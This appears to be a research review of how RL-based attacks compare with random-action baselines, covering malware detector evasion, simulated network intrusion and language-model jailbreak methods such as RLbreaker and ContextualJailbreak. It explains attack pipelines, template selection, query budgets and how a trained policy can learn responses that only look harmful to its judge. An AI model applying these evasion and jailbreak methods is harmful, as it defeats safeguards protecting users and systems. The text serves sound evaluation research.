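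The remaining 11 points cannot be credited to the state alone, because REPLICANT also learns when to query the target and the two methods train differently. Still, the bandit's results support Song and colleagues' view for some detectors and count against it for others.

#### Earlier learned attacks with the same modifications

McFadden and colleagues also adapted four other reinforcement-learning attacks, all originally designed for Windows malware. The most striking comparison is between these attacks and the random agent, but it is easy to miss because their results are in separate tables.

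| Method | Learning algorithm | Same-design substitute | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | PPO | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| MEME | PPO | 89.8% | 73.2% |
| MAB-Malware | bandit | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| PSP-Mal | DQN variant | 63.9% | 59.7% |
| Random | none | 62.6% | 59.4% |
| MERLIN | DQN | 61.5% | 59.5% |
| AIMED-RL | DQN variant | 58.4% | 56.6% |

The three attacks based on DQN were no better than random choice on average, or only negligibly so.

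These results do not establish how well the original attacks work. The DQN attacks each trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, which allows about 32 tries of each of the 3,143 modifications. REPLICANT trained for 25,000 episodes. But MEME had only 6,144 training steps, about two per modification, and still beat random choice by 27 points, so a shortage of training can't fully explain the DQN results. McFadden and colleagues left out the stage in which MEME builds its own copy of the target. DQN may perform poorly with so many modifications to choose from, since it did about as well as PPO when there were only ten.

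Two published attacks that don't use reinforcement learning also failed to clearly beat the random agent. AdvDroidZero, a tree search, succeeded on 61.5% of files in both settings. EvadeDroid beat random choice by 7 points when the substitute resembled the target, but trailed by 3 points across all combinations. EvadeDroid relies on the substitute's confidence scores, which were apparently a poor guide to a dissimilar target.

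#### Old detectors make learning look less useful

McFadden and colleagues repeated the attacks with malware of different ages.

| Malware collected | Random | REPLICANT | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the detector's training year | 46.2% | 70.0% | 23.8 points |
| One year later | 58.9% | 78.7% | 19.8 points |
| Two years later | 77.1% | 89.4% | 12.3 points |
| Three years later | 87.6% | 95.4% | 7.8 points |

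The attacks were the same throughout, but the detectors were increasingly out of date. They already missed most of the newer malware without any attack and probably only just caught much of the rest, so almost any modification was enough to evade them. The last row covers only the older set of detectors. When the researchers required at least four antivirus scanners, instead of two, to flag an app before labelling it as malware in the training data, the policy gain across all combinations fell from 19.4 to 12.3 points.

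#### Two results that need the random arm

The study also compares two ways of using a trained policy. The policy can attack the target directly, with up to 20 queries per file, or it can attack the substitute and send the finished file to the target once. The direct attack succeeded on 78.8% of files, while sending finished files succeeded on 43.3%. McFadden and colleagues conclude that a learned policy transfers better than the files it produces. Part of the difference comes from the number of tries, because the random agent, which also had 20 queries, reached 59.4%. The extra tries don't explain the whole difference, since the direct attack overtook the finished files within three queries on average.

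McFadden and colleagues also retrained detectors on files from REPLICANT. These detectors missed only 9.9% of files from a stronger version of the attack, which could see the detector's scores, while detectors retrained on files from a greedy attack called APG missed 62.4%. The researchers attribute the better protection to the variety of REPLICANT's files. A random agent also produces varied files and needs no training, so it would have been the natural control, but this part of the study did not include one.

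### Intruders in a simulated network

Ondřej and colleagues simulate a company network with 11 machines. An intruder starts on a randomly chosen office computer and has 100 steps to reach the server network, find the machine with the valuable data, take control of it and copy the data out. They trained agents on five versions of the network and tested them on a sixth. The six versions differed only in the machines' addresses. Every machine kept its role and connections, so a person would hardly notice the change.

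| Agent | Success with new addresses |
|---|---|
| Double DQN, which reads a text description of the network | 0% |
| DQN, two versions | 2.1% and 3.1% |
| Reptile, which practises on the new network first | 2.8% |
| Random | 6.0% |
| MAML, which practises on the new network first | 40.0% |
| LLM-BERT, small language models trained to imitate ReAct | 51.6% |
| Conceptual Q-learning, which describes machines by their role | 65.5% |
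| ReAct, a prompted large language model | 95.1% |

Four trained agents did worse than the random one. When the DQN agents trained and were tested on a single version of the network, they succeeded in 25% and 35% of episodes, for policy gains of about 19 and 29 points. With new addresses, their gains were −4 and −3 points. (Another table gives the second version 2.5% instead of 3.1%.)

Ondřej and colleagues conclude that these agents depended on the addresses. There is direct evidence of this for double DQN, because the numerical code for its text description changed a lot when only the addresses changed. The ordinary DQN's input contained no addresses, only 12 numbers such as how many services a machine runs. In the paper's later analysis of behaviour, the ordinary DQN's success rate was about the same on a familiar network as on the new one, and below the random baseline on both. This suggests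 that training on five networks in turn had failed before the addresses changed. The paper is also inconsistent about double DQN's success rate on familiar networks, which it gives as 100% in one place and zero in another.

Even on a single network, the DQN agents did better during training (48% and 52%) than in the final test (25% and 35%). The DQN in MERLIN showed the same drop on the commercial product. During training, these agents occasionally choose actions at random, which can stop them from repeating a useless one. It would be worth testing the trained agents with a little randomness left in.

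#### Practice on the target

MAML and Reptile get 150 practice episodes on the new network before the researchers measure their success rate, while the random agent gets none. This is fair for comparing how well each acts afterwards, but an intruder needs to succeed only once. At 6% per episode, the chance that random choice succeeds at least once in 150 episodes is 1 − 0.94¹⁵⁰, or 99.99%, and the expected number of successes is nine. The practice would be worthwhile only if failures during it had milder consequences for the intruder than failures afterwards, or if the intruder could practise on a copy of the network.

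#### Success without training on the task

ReAct chooses actions with the language model gpt-oss-120b, which had no training in the simulator. Its prompt contains the rules, the current state, some examples and its last ten actions. It won 250 of 263 episodes, and 12 of its 13 losses came from repeatedly proposing invalid actions. Its 89-point lead over the random agent comes from the model's prior training and the prompt. The paper describes its ±22-point margin on ReAct's success rate as a sign of instability, but any yes-or-no outcome with a 95% success rate has a standard deviation of about 22 points. The standard error over 263 episodes is only 1.3 points.

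The conceptual agent was trained only in the simulator but can also handle new addresses. It identifies a machine by features such as the services it offers, so changing the machine's address doesn't affect the agent. It needed 331,000 training episodes, and its 59.5-point lead over random choice also includes the effect of the hand-written filters described earlier. Ondřej and colleagues warn that the agents are complete designs with different resources, so the differences between them can't be attributed to a single component.

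### Why long chains defeat random choice

In the network task, an intruder cannot copy data it hasn't found, or search a machine it doesn't control. Suppose a task takes k useful steps in order, a policy picks the next useful step with probability q, and other steps only waste time. The policy succeeds within T steps if it makes at least k useful choices:

P(success) = Σ C(T, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ᵀ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to T

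where C(T, j) is the number of ways to place j useful choices among T steps. The table uses a limit of 100 steps. The random agent finds the next useful step 5% of the time and a learned policy 25% of the time.

| Useful steps needed | Random | Learned | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |
| 3 | 88% | 100% | 12 points |
| 5 | 56% | 100% | 44 points |
| 8 | 13% | 100% | 87 points |
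| 10 | 3% | 100% | 97 points |

The learned policy is five times as likely to choose a useful action in every row, but this hardly affects the success rate until the chain gets long. ReAct's fastest win took eight steps. If that is the length of the chain, the random agent's 6% success rate corresponds to a q of about 4.2%, or one useful action in 24. This only roughly fits the researchers' estimate of 10 to 100 valid actions at a typical step, because there may be several routes and the list of valid actions grows as the intruder discovers more.

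Windows malware is near the top of the table because one or two changes are usually enough. A random agent choosing among ten modifications has a 99% chance of drawing any particular pair within 50 steps, but only a 41% chance within ten steps.

A long chain also makes learning harder, since an untrained agent acting at random seldom reaches the reward. At a 6% success rate, 1,000 training episodes contain only about 60 successes to learn from. The potential policy gain is large, but an agent may never achieve it, as the DQN results show. To make learning easier, double DQN and the conceptual agent were trained with rewards for any change in the agent's knowledge or penalties for steps that achieved nothing.

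### Comparing the cases

Dividing the policy's gain over random choice by the share of items on which random choice fails shows how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved. The gain was 10 of a possible 10 points for Grayscale and 55 of a possible 75 for Ember.

| Attack | Actions | Step limit | Feedback in training | Random | Best learned | Gain (points) | Room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
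| Anderson and colleagues | at least 10 | 10 | verdict | 14.75% | 16.25% | 1.5 | 2% |
| *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples* | 10 | 50 | verdict | 36.9% | 53.8% | 17 | 27% |
| MERLIN, commercial product | 16 | not given | verdict | 50% | 70% | 20 | 40% |
| MERLIN, Ember | 16 | not given | score | 25% | 80% | 55 | 73% |
| REPLICANT, all combinations | 1,739–4,804 | 100 | verdict | 59.4% | 78.8% | 19 | 48% |
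| REPLICANT, same-design substitute | 1,739–4,804 | 100 | verdict | 62.6% | 96.6% | 34 | 91% |
| Network, conceptual agent | up to 1,034 | 100 | reward for progress | 6.0% | 65.5% | 60 | 63% |

A low random success rate leaves trained agents room to improve, but they may not improve much. Random choice succeeded less often in the 2018 attack than in any of the later malware attacks, yet the trained agents barely outperformed it.

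Detailed feedback seems to help. MERLIN's agents received Ember's score after every change and used 73% of the room, while the agents that received only verdicts from a classifier of the same design used 27%. But the two studies also used different files, modifications and algorithms, so feedback may not explain the difference. REPLICANT shows that verdicts can be enough if the attacker has a substitute detector to practise on without limit.

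Anderson and colleagues expected an agent to learn more easily if its description of a file overlapped with the features the target uses, if it could see the effects of its actions, and if those actions could change any of the target's features. Their agents saw the same features as the classifier and still gained almost nothing, so overlap is evidently not enough. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples* deliberately gave its agents different features and got a gain of 17 points.

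Gains over the random baseline were largest when the target resembled what the agent had trained on. REPLICANT's gain fell by 15 points once dissimilar substitutes were included, and PPO's turned negative on commercial antivirus products. MAB-Malware's files also did worse than random ones on those products, although its bandit had done best on the original classifier. A random agent isn't trained on any target, so it is most useful as a baseline in tests on unfamiliar ones.

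The size of the action set is a poor predictor of the gain by itself. An attack with sixteen modifications gained 55 points on Ember, where one modification was much stronger than most of the others. With thousands of modifications, REPLICANT's gain ranged from 17 to 73 points depending on the detector. That range is the best evidence among these studies for the effect of the target, because McFadden and colleagues changed the detector while keeping the attack method and budget fixed. None of the studies varied the feedback or the chain length in the same way.

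## Attacks on language models

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. In most of the attacks below, a policy chooses a kind of rewriting and a helper language model carries it out. The helper's wording varies, so here too the executor adds its own random search. Success is also harder to define than in malware attacks, where a classifier either flags a file or doesn't. In jailbreaks, another language model usually judges whether the response really answers the harmful request.

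### RLbreaker and its random agent

RLbreaker, the 2024 attack behind the grid-search argument, starts each attempt from a template, a reusable text into which the program inserts the request. At each of up to five steps, a small network takes a numerical summary of the current text as input and picks one of five actions. Each action is a kind of rewriting, which GPT-3.5 carries out. In training, the reward is the similarity between the target's response and a reference answer from a model without safety training. In testing, GPT-4 judges whether the response answers the request.

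Chen and colleagues used 40% of AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful requests, for training and 60% for testing. They compared RLbreaker with other attacks, including GPTFUZZER, the source of RLbreaker's five kinds of rewriting, which picks among them at random.

| Target | RLbreaker | GPTFUZZER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 100% | 72% | 28 points |
| Vicuna-13b | 91% | 81% | 10 points |
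| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 57% | 43 points |
| Llama2-7b | 74% | 45% | 29 points |
| Llama2-70b | 53% | 15% | 38 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 10% | 27 points |

These differences don't measure the effect of the policy alone, because GPTFUZZER also used a different helper model, a different stopping rule and its own way of choosing templates. The helper model and stopping rule probably matter little, which leaves the choice of templates and the policy as the likely causes. RLbreaker did about as well with GPTFUZZER's helper model, and giving GPTFUZZER RLbreaker's stopping rule raised its success rate on Llama2-7b only from 45% to 47%.

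The paper's ablation provides a closer control by replacing the policy with a random agent on Llama2-7b and GPT-3.5. The paper reports a "notable decrease" but shows the random agent's scores only in a bar chart, so readers can't precisely calculate the trained policy's advantage over it or put an interval around that advantage. A version in which an ordinary language model chose the rewriting also did worse than the trained policy.

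### Inherited templates

Chen and colleagues also don't make clear whether the random agent in their ablation started from the templates RLbreaker produced during training or from the original, hand-written ones. They write that the agent needed no training and went straight to the test requests. In testing, RLbreaker starts from the templates it produced. If five steps fail, it starts again from another, up to a limit of 200, 500 or 1,000 templates depending on the target.

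The hypothetical success rates below show how much this could matter. The third row adds an arm that the paper doesn't have, in which a random agent has a training phase of the same length and keeps the templates that work.

| Starting templates | Random choice in testing | Learned choice in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 30% |
| Collected by the learned policy | 60% | 70% |
| Collected by a random agent | 55% | 65% |

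If the random agent started from the original templates, the ablation would show a drop of 50 points, from 70% to 20%. If it started from the collected templates, the drop would be 10 points. In the first case, the whole template collection counts as the policy's contribution, and in the second it counts as part of the action set. Neither drop measures how good a collection random rewriting would have produced. Measuring that requires the random agent to make the choices in both phases, which gives a gain of 15 points here.

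The number of tries is also unclear. On Llama2-7b, the limit was 500 templates of five steps each, or 2,500 queries for each request that never succeeds. About 80 test requests failed, which would take about 200,000 queries, but the paper caps the total at 10,000. Both limits can hold only if training produced far fewer than 500 templates.

The same question applies to RLbreaker's transfer tests, which moved both the policy and the collected templates to a new target together. An attack trained on Llama2-7b succeeded on 75% of requests against Vicuna-7b, compared with 34% for GPTFUZZER. An attack trained on Vicuna-7b succeeded on 20% of requests against Llama2-7b, slightly less than GPTFUZZER's 23%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a well-defended target forces the agent to learn a more sophisticated policy. But templates that work on a well-defended target would probably also work on a weaker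 one if they were chosen at random.

### A decomposition without a random agent

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) rebuilt RLbreaker's framework in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* and varied its components one at a time on four small open models. They say that earlier work lacked a control group, although RLbreaker's ablation had a random agent. Their own control sends the requests unmodified, and there is no random agent in the main text or appendices. The table shows success rates with 95% intervals over five training seeds. The dense reward scores every response by its similarity to a reference answer, while the sparse reward counts only successes.

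| Target | Unmodified requests | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.75% (2–26) | 36.8% (35–38) | 32.4% (27–38) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (16–34) | 35.2% (34–37) | 31.4% (29–34) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3–29) | 46.4% (45–48) | 63.1% (57–69) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% (28–49) | 49.4% (47–51) | 59.2% (55–64) |

The 23-point improvement on the smallest Llama model combines the effects of the templates, the helper's rewriting, the extra tries and the policy. On the larger Llama model, the total improvement is only 6 to 10 points. The gain from the policy must be smaller than that total, unless random rewriting works worse than no rewriting.

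A success rate that rises during training wouldn't settle the question, because the framework has a second learning mechanism. Rewritten templates that succeed join a queue, and each episode starts from the template with the highest value of

r/(n + 1) + 0.5 · √(2 ln t/(n + 1))

where r is the total reward the template has earned, n the number of times the program has used it, and t the number of episodes so far. The first term favours templates with a good record and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. After 100 episodes, a template that has earned 6 points in nine uses scores 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08. A new one scores 1.52, so it goes first. If it earns nothing, its score falls to 1.07 and the proven template is back in front. The starting templates can therefore improve during training even if the choice of rewriting stays random. A random agent with the same queue would show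 how much of the rise comes from the policy.

Two of the findings are hard to interpret as evidence about learning without a random-action agent for comparison. PPO and a version of DQN performed alike. They may have found equally good policies, or both may have learned little, with the queue accounting for most of their performance.

Both algorithms also did worse when Mohammedalamen and colleagues added five actions to the original five. The researchers suggest that a larger set makes it harder to explore the actions and work out which one led to a reward. A simpler possibility is that the new actions were weaker, so any agent that used them as often as the old ones would do worse. A policy that had learned which actions worked would have ignored the weak ones, so the drop suggests that neither algorithm had learned this in the training it received. It doesn't show how much either had learned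 with five actions.

The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusion that dense rewards and longer episodes are the main drivers of success. Dense rewards did better on the two Llama models and worse on the other two, although they did better in every test where a separate safety model screened the messages. Longer episodes raised success against the Llama models, lowered it against Qwen and made no clear difference against Tiny-aya. Longer episodes would also give a random agent more rewrites.

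### How strong is the rewriting itself?

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured single actions without any learning. They applied each of 12 kinds of rewriting to all 520 AdvBench requests and sent the rewritten requests to three models. They chose older models that refuse most direct requests but don't block every weak attack.

| Target | Average of all 12 | Strongest one | Average of the other 11 |
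|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chat model | 11.9% | 63.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.8% | 69.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 46.6% | 3.4% |

The average success rate of all 12 kinds of rewriting is the success rate of a random agent with one try. The same kind was strongest on all three targets, so a policy that always chose it would beat the random agent by 40 to 55 percentage points without reading the request. A policy gain of that size on a similar action set may therefore reflect one good action. More tries would shrink the gap only slowly, because a random agent has just a 35% chance of choosing the strongest action at least once in five tries.

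Bugnot and colleagues then applied all 132 ordered pairs of different actions. They counted a pair as successful if traces of both rewrites remained and the pair outperformed each action alone. Only 5–14% of pairs succeeded, depending on the target, and no pair outperformed both of its actions on all three targets. This leaves few good combinations for a policy to learn, at least in two-step sequences.

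The same result also affects how the random agent should be built. If each step rewrites the previous step's output, a weak second rewrite can spoil a strong first one. An agent that rewrites the original request on every try avoids this problem. When the learned policy builds on earlier rewrites, the main random agent should too, but a second random agent that starts from the original request each time would show whether accumulating rewrites hurts performance.

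Averages taken from an adaptive attack are less reliable than these separate measurements. *AdversaBench* (2026) used an epsilon-greedy rule, which usually picks the action with the best record so far and occasionally picks at random. Two of its five actions succeeded every time, but the rule chose one only four times and the other only twice. The other three, chosen 11, 13 and 16 times, succeeded 56–64% of the time. If all five actions were equally good, those six uses would still all succeed about 6% of the time. An adaptive rule can also use some actions mostly on requests where others have already failed, so the averages may reflect differences between the requests as well as between the actions.

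#### Repeated random sampling

Best-of-N Jailbreaking, a method by Hughes and colleagues, trains no policy. Bugnot and colleagues describe it as making random changes to a request and sampling until one version gets a harmful response, with high success rates against models including GPT-4o. A trained attack should beat it with the same number of samples.

Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) show in *ContextualJailbreak* how much more often an attack that picks its actions at random succeeds when it is allowed more tries. For each try, the program randomly picks one of five kinds of rewriting, and a language model writes a new message. The table gives the percentage of 50 requests that led to a substantially harmful response within each limit on tries.

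| Target | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 74% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On gpt-oss-120B, which refused every direct request, a better method than choosing actions at random could add at most 60 points with ten attempts and at most 10 points with a hundred attempts. On Qwen3-8B, it could add nothing even with ten attempts.

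This attack still learns from its earlier attempts, so it is not a random agent. The program gives the model that writes each message up to two earlier attempts, with their scores and the judge's reasons. It groups earlier attempts by score and draws mostly from the best groups. At the start of a run, given two groups with normalised scores of 0.8 and 0.4, it draws from the better one about 93% of the time. Drawing the examples uniformly, or leaving them out, would show how much this selection contributes.

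Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also varied the number of actions on gpt-oss-20B. With 100 attempts, the share of requests that received the highest harm score was 86% with three actions, 90% with four, 88% with five, 82% with six or seven, 80% with eight and 86% with nine. The attack never learns which action to choose, so the dip can't be explained by that choice being harder to learn. Weaker actions may have used up attempts, which could also have happened in the experiment by Mohammedalamen and colleagues. However, the evidence is weak because, with only 50 requests, the 10-point difference between four and eight actions has a 95% interval from about −4 to 24.

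### Two attacks with a random agent

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of this kind in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*. Their policy chooses among 17 kinds of rewriting, with up to five steps per request. They trained it with PPO on 200 AdvBench requests and tested it on other requests, with Qwen3-8B as the target. Their preferred reward uses the target's internal signals, so training requires access to the model itself.

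| Choice of action | Success rate | Average steps per success |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 64% | 4.53 |
| One fixed action | 74% | 2.80 |
| Learned, rewarded only for success | 82% | 3.10 |
| Learned, rewarded by the judge's score | 88% | 2.45 |
| Learned, rewarded by internal signals | 96% | 1.71 |

The best policy gains 32 points over the random agent and 22 over the fixed action. The reported percentages suggest a test set of 150 requests, which would give 95% intervals of about 24 to 40 points and 14 to 30 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the improvement can't come from the larger action set alone, and the results support them. But they tried only one of the 17 actions on its own, and another might have done better. They also don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

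The random agent's 64% success rate does not come entirely from its action set. The paper does not report how often the starting messages succeed without further rewriting. In a separate analysis of the same target, 42 of 100 hand-made attempts succeeded without any policy, so the starting messages may account for much of the 64%.

The random agent's average of 4.53 steps is suspiciously high. With a five-step limit and the same chance of success at every step, successes would take at most 3 steps on average. If the 4.53 covers only successes, more than half of them came at the fifth step. If it also counts each failure as five steps, the successes still average about 4.3. The trained policies and the fixed action show no such delay. Random rewrites might need several steps to build up an effect, but late successes could also mean that the success check ran less often in the random arm, as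 mentioned earlier, in which case the 64% success rate would be too low. A count of successes at each step, for every arm, would help settle this.

If the figures are taken at face value, the random agent needs about 7.3 queries per success, including failed attacks, and the best policy needs about 1.9. Training took 6,000 steps, so the policy would need roughly 1,100 successes to save as many queries as it used in training.

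#### When an agent never repeats an action

*MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of choosing among 21 ways to disguise a request. The learned policy stores expected rewards for each target and category of request, and it never repeats a disguise on the same request. The random version picks at random from the disguises it hasn't yet tried on that request. The table shows results on the 400 requests in HarmBench, another standard collection.

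| Choice of action | Falcon3-10B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Random untried action | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| Learned, without earlier results | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Fixed ranking from earlier results | 79.5% | 72.8% |
| Learned, starting from earlier results | 83.0% | 77.8% |

The full method gains 10.8 points over random choice on Falcon3 (95% interval 5 to 17) and 6.8 on InternLM2.5 (1 to 13). A fixed ranking of the actions provides 7.3 of those points on Falcon3 but only 1.8 on InternLM2.5. To build the ranking, the researchers first tried all 21 actions on 520 requests, which took 10,920 queries per target. They write that learning without these earlier results consistently beats the fixed ranking, but on Falcon3 it did 3.3 points worse.

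The advantage also depends on the benchmark. StrongREJECT grades harmful responses from 0 to 1. Against Falcon3, the full method averaged 0.741 on this benchmark and random choice 0.723, while both intermediate versions scored slightly higher than the full method. Against InternLM2.5, the full method scored 0.531 and random choice 0.438.

If the policy can't repeat an action, it decides only the order in which actions are tried. With a budget that covered all 21 actions, every order would include the same ones, so the policy gain would be zero apart from randomness in the rewriting or the target. In the earlier single-action tests, most actions succeeded on fewer than 70% of requests, but for every target that wasn't a reasoning model, at least one of the 21 succeeded on more than 93%.

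### Attackers that are language models

In another family of attacks, the policy is a language model that writes the whole message, and reinforcement learning changes its weights. Each action is a token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trace this approach to a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues and list seven later papers on training such attackers with PPO.

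Choosing tokens uniformly at random produces gibberish, so it would almost never succeed, and any attacker that could write sentences would beat it. In RLbreaker's ablation, one version trained a small language model with 137 million parameters to add tokens to the request, and its success rate was zero. A uniform random agent would presumably have scored zero as well, so comparing the two would show little about the effect of training.

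The useful control is the same language model before reinforcement learning, given the same instructions, requests and number of samples. The untrained policy is the right baseline here, unlike in RLGPA, because its initial weights contain everything the model learned from ordinary text. Some attackers learn to imitate example attacks before reinforcement learning. For them, the control should be the model after the imitation stage, or the measured benefit of reinforcement learning will include the benefit of the examples.

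A trained attacker can beat an untrained one when each gets one sample per request, yet lose when each gets many. Suppose the untrained attacker writes varied messages, each with a 5% chance of success on any request. Training teaches it one style, which succeeds half the time on 60% of the requests and never on the rest.

| Samples per request | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker | Policy gain |
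|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 20 | 64% | 60% | −4 points |
| 50 | 92% | 60% | −32 points |

The trained attacker is six times as likely as the untrained one to succeed with a single message, but its messages are no longer varied enough to succeed on the remaining requests. Comparing 20 samples from the trained attacker with one from the untrained attacker would therefore show a gain of 55 points, even though training causes a small loss when both get 20 samples.

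Sampling temperature controls how varied a model's output is, and a setting that suits the trained attacker may make the untrained one repeat itself or lose coherence. Choosing the best temperature for each on separate practice requests is fairer than using one setting for both. The instructions need the same care, because poor ones may make an untrained model fail for reasons unrelated to its lack of training.

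### Judges

The choice of judge can change both the size and the sign of a policy gain. Chen and colleagues scored RLbreaker and GPTFUZZER on Vicuna-7b in four ways.

| Measure | RLbreaker | GPTFUZZER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides that the response answers the request | 100% | 72% |
| Response contains no refusal phrase | 33% | 92% |
| A detector finds harmful content | 100% | 100% |
| Average similarity to a reference answer, from 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

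RLbreaker's ranking depends on the measure. It is 28 points ahead by the first, 60 behind by the second and level by the third. The researchers give good reasons for preferring the first. A response can include a refusal phrase and still answer the request, and the detector can flag harmful text that is unrelated to the request.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues avoid language-model judges, citing evidence that these often do no better than chance when the attack, target or data change. They count a response as a success if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.7 and it contains no refusal words. This measure also has problems. The smallest Llama model refused most unmodified requests, yet the average similarity for those requests was 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the trained attack. The researchers acknowledge that some reference answers may be refusals. The one successful response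 they print scored 0.93, but the visible part is mostly ordinary safety advice.

The threshold for success also matters. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues grade responses from 0 to 5. Crescendo, a hand-designed attack they used for comparison, reached at least 4 on 56–78% of requests, depending on the target, but reached 5 on only 8–24%. ContextualJailbreak reached at least 4 on 90–100% and 5 on 72–94%, so its lead is much larger under the stricter threshold. That threshold suits ContextualJailbreak's stopping rule, because the attack keeps searching until a response scores 5 or the budget runs out.

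#### False alarms and the best of many tries

Most jailbreak attacks are evaluated with best-of-k scoring, which counts a request as a success if any of k responses passes the judge. Each try therefore gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96 of 100 responses, which is good accuracy for single responses. If two of the four errors were false alarms among the 51 harmless responses, the false-alarm rate would be about 4%. By the retry formula, a request that never really succeeds would then have an 18% chance of passing at least once in five tries. With 100 tries, even a 1% rate would give it a 63% chance. The real figures may be lower because similar responses tend to get the same verdict, but the error still grows with the number of tries.

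False alarms by the judge can hide a policy gain or create an apparent one. Both arms have five tries. In the first row below, the judge has a 4% false-alarm rate for both arms. In the second, the rate is 10% for the learned policy's messages.

| | Real success, random | Real success, learned | Judged success, random | Judged success, learned | Real gain | Judged gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
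| Equal false alarms | 30% | 60% | 43% | 67% | 30 points | 24 points |
| More false alarms for the learned policy | 30% | 30% | 43% | 59% | 0 points | 16 points |

With equal error rates, the judged gain is too small because the random agent fails more often, giving the judge more failures to mistake for successes. The case in the second row is a particular risk when the judge's score is also the training reward, because a policy, unlike a random agent, can then learn to produce responses that look harmful to the judge but contain nothing useful.

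*ContextualJailbreak* uses the same main judge to guide the search, stop it and measure the final success rate, with up to 100 attempts. The paper treats this as a limitation and leaves human checks and multiple judges to future work. *MetaCipher* stops when its own judge reports a success, but on JailbreakBench, another set of requests, the benchmark's grader determines the final result. Some attacks stopped too early because the two disagreed. A separate final grader keeps these false successes out of the success rate, but the attack still loses its remaining attempts.

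Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the target and requests match. Chen and colleagues found that replacing the rival attacks' stopping rules with the GPT-4 judge raised those attacks' success rates on Llama2-7b by 0.3 to 7.5 percentage points. Using the same judge for the learned policy and the random agent removes this problem within a paper, but the judge can still make errors. To estimate its error rates separately for each agent, people who don't know which agent produced a response should grade a sample from both, including responses the judge rejected.
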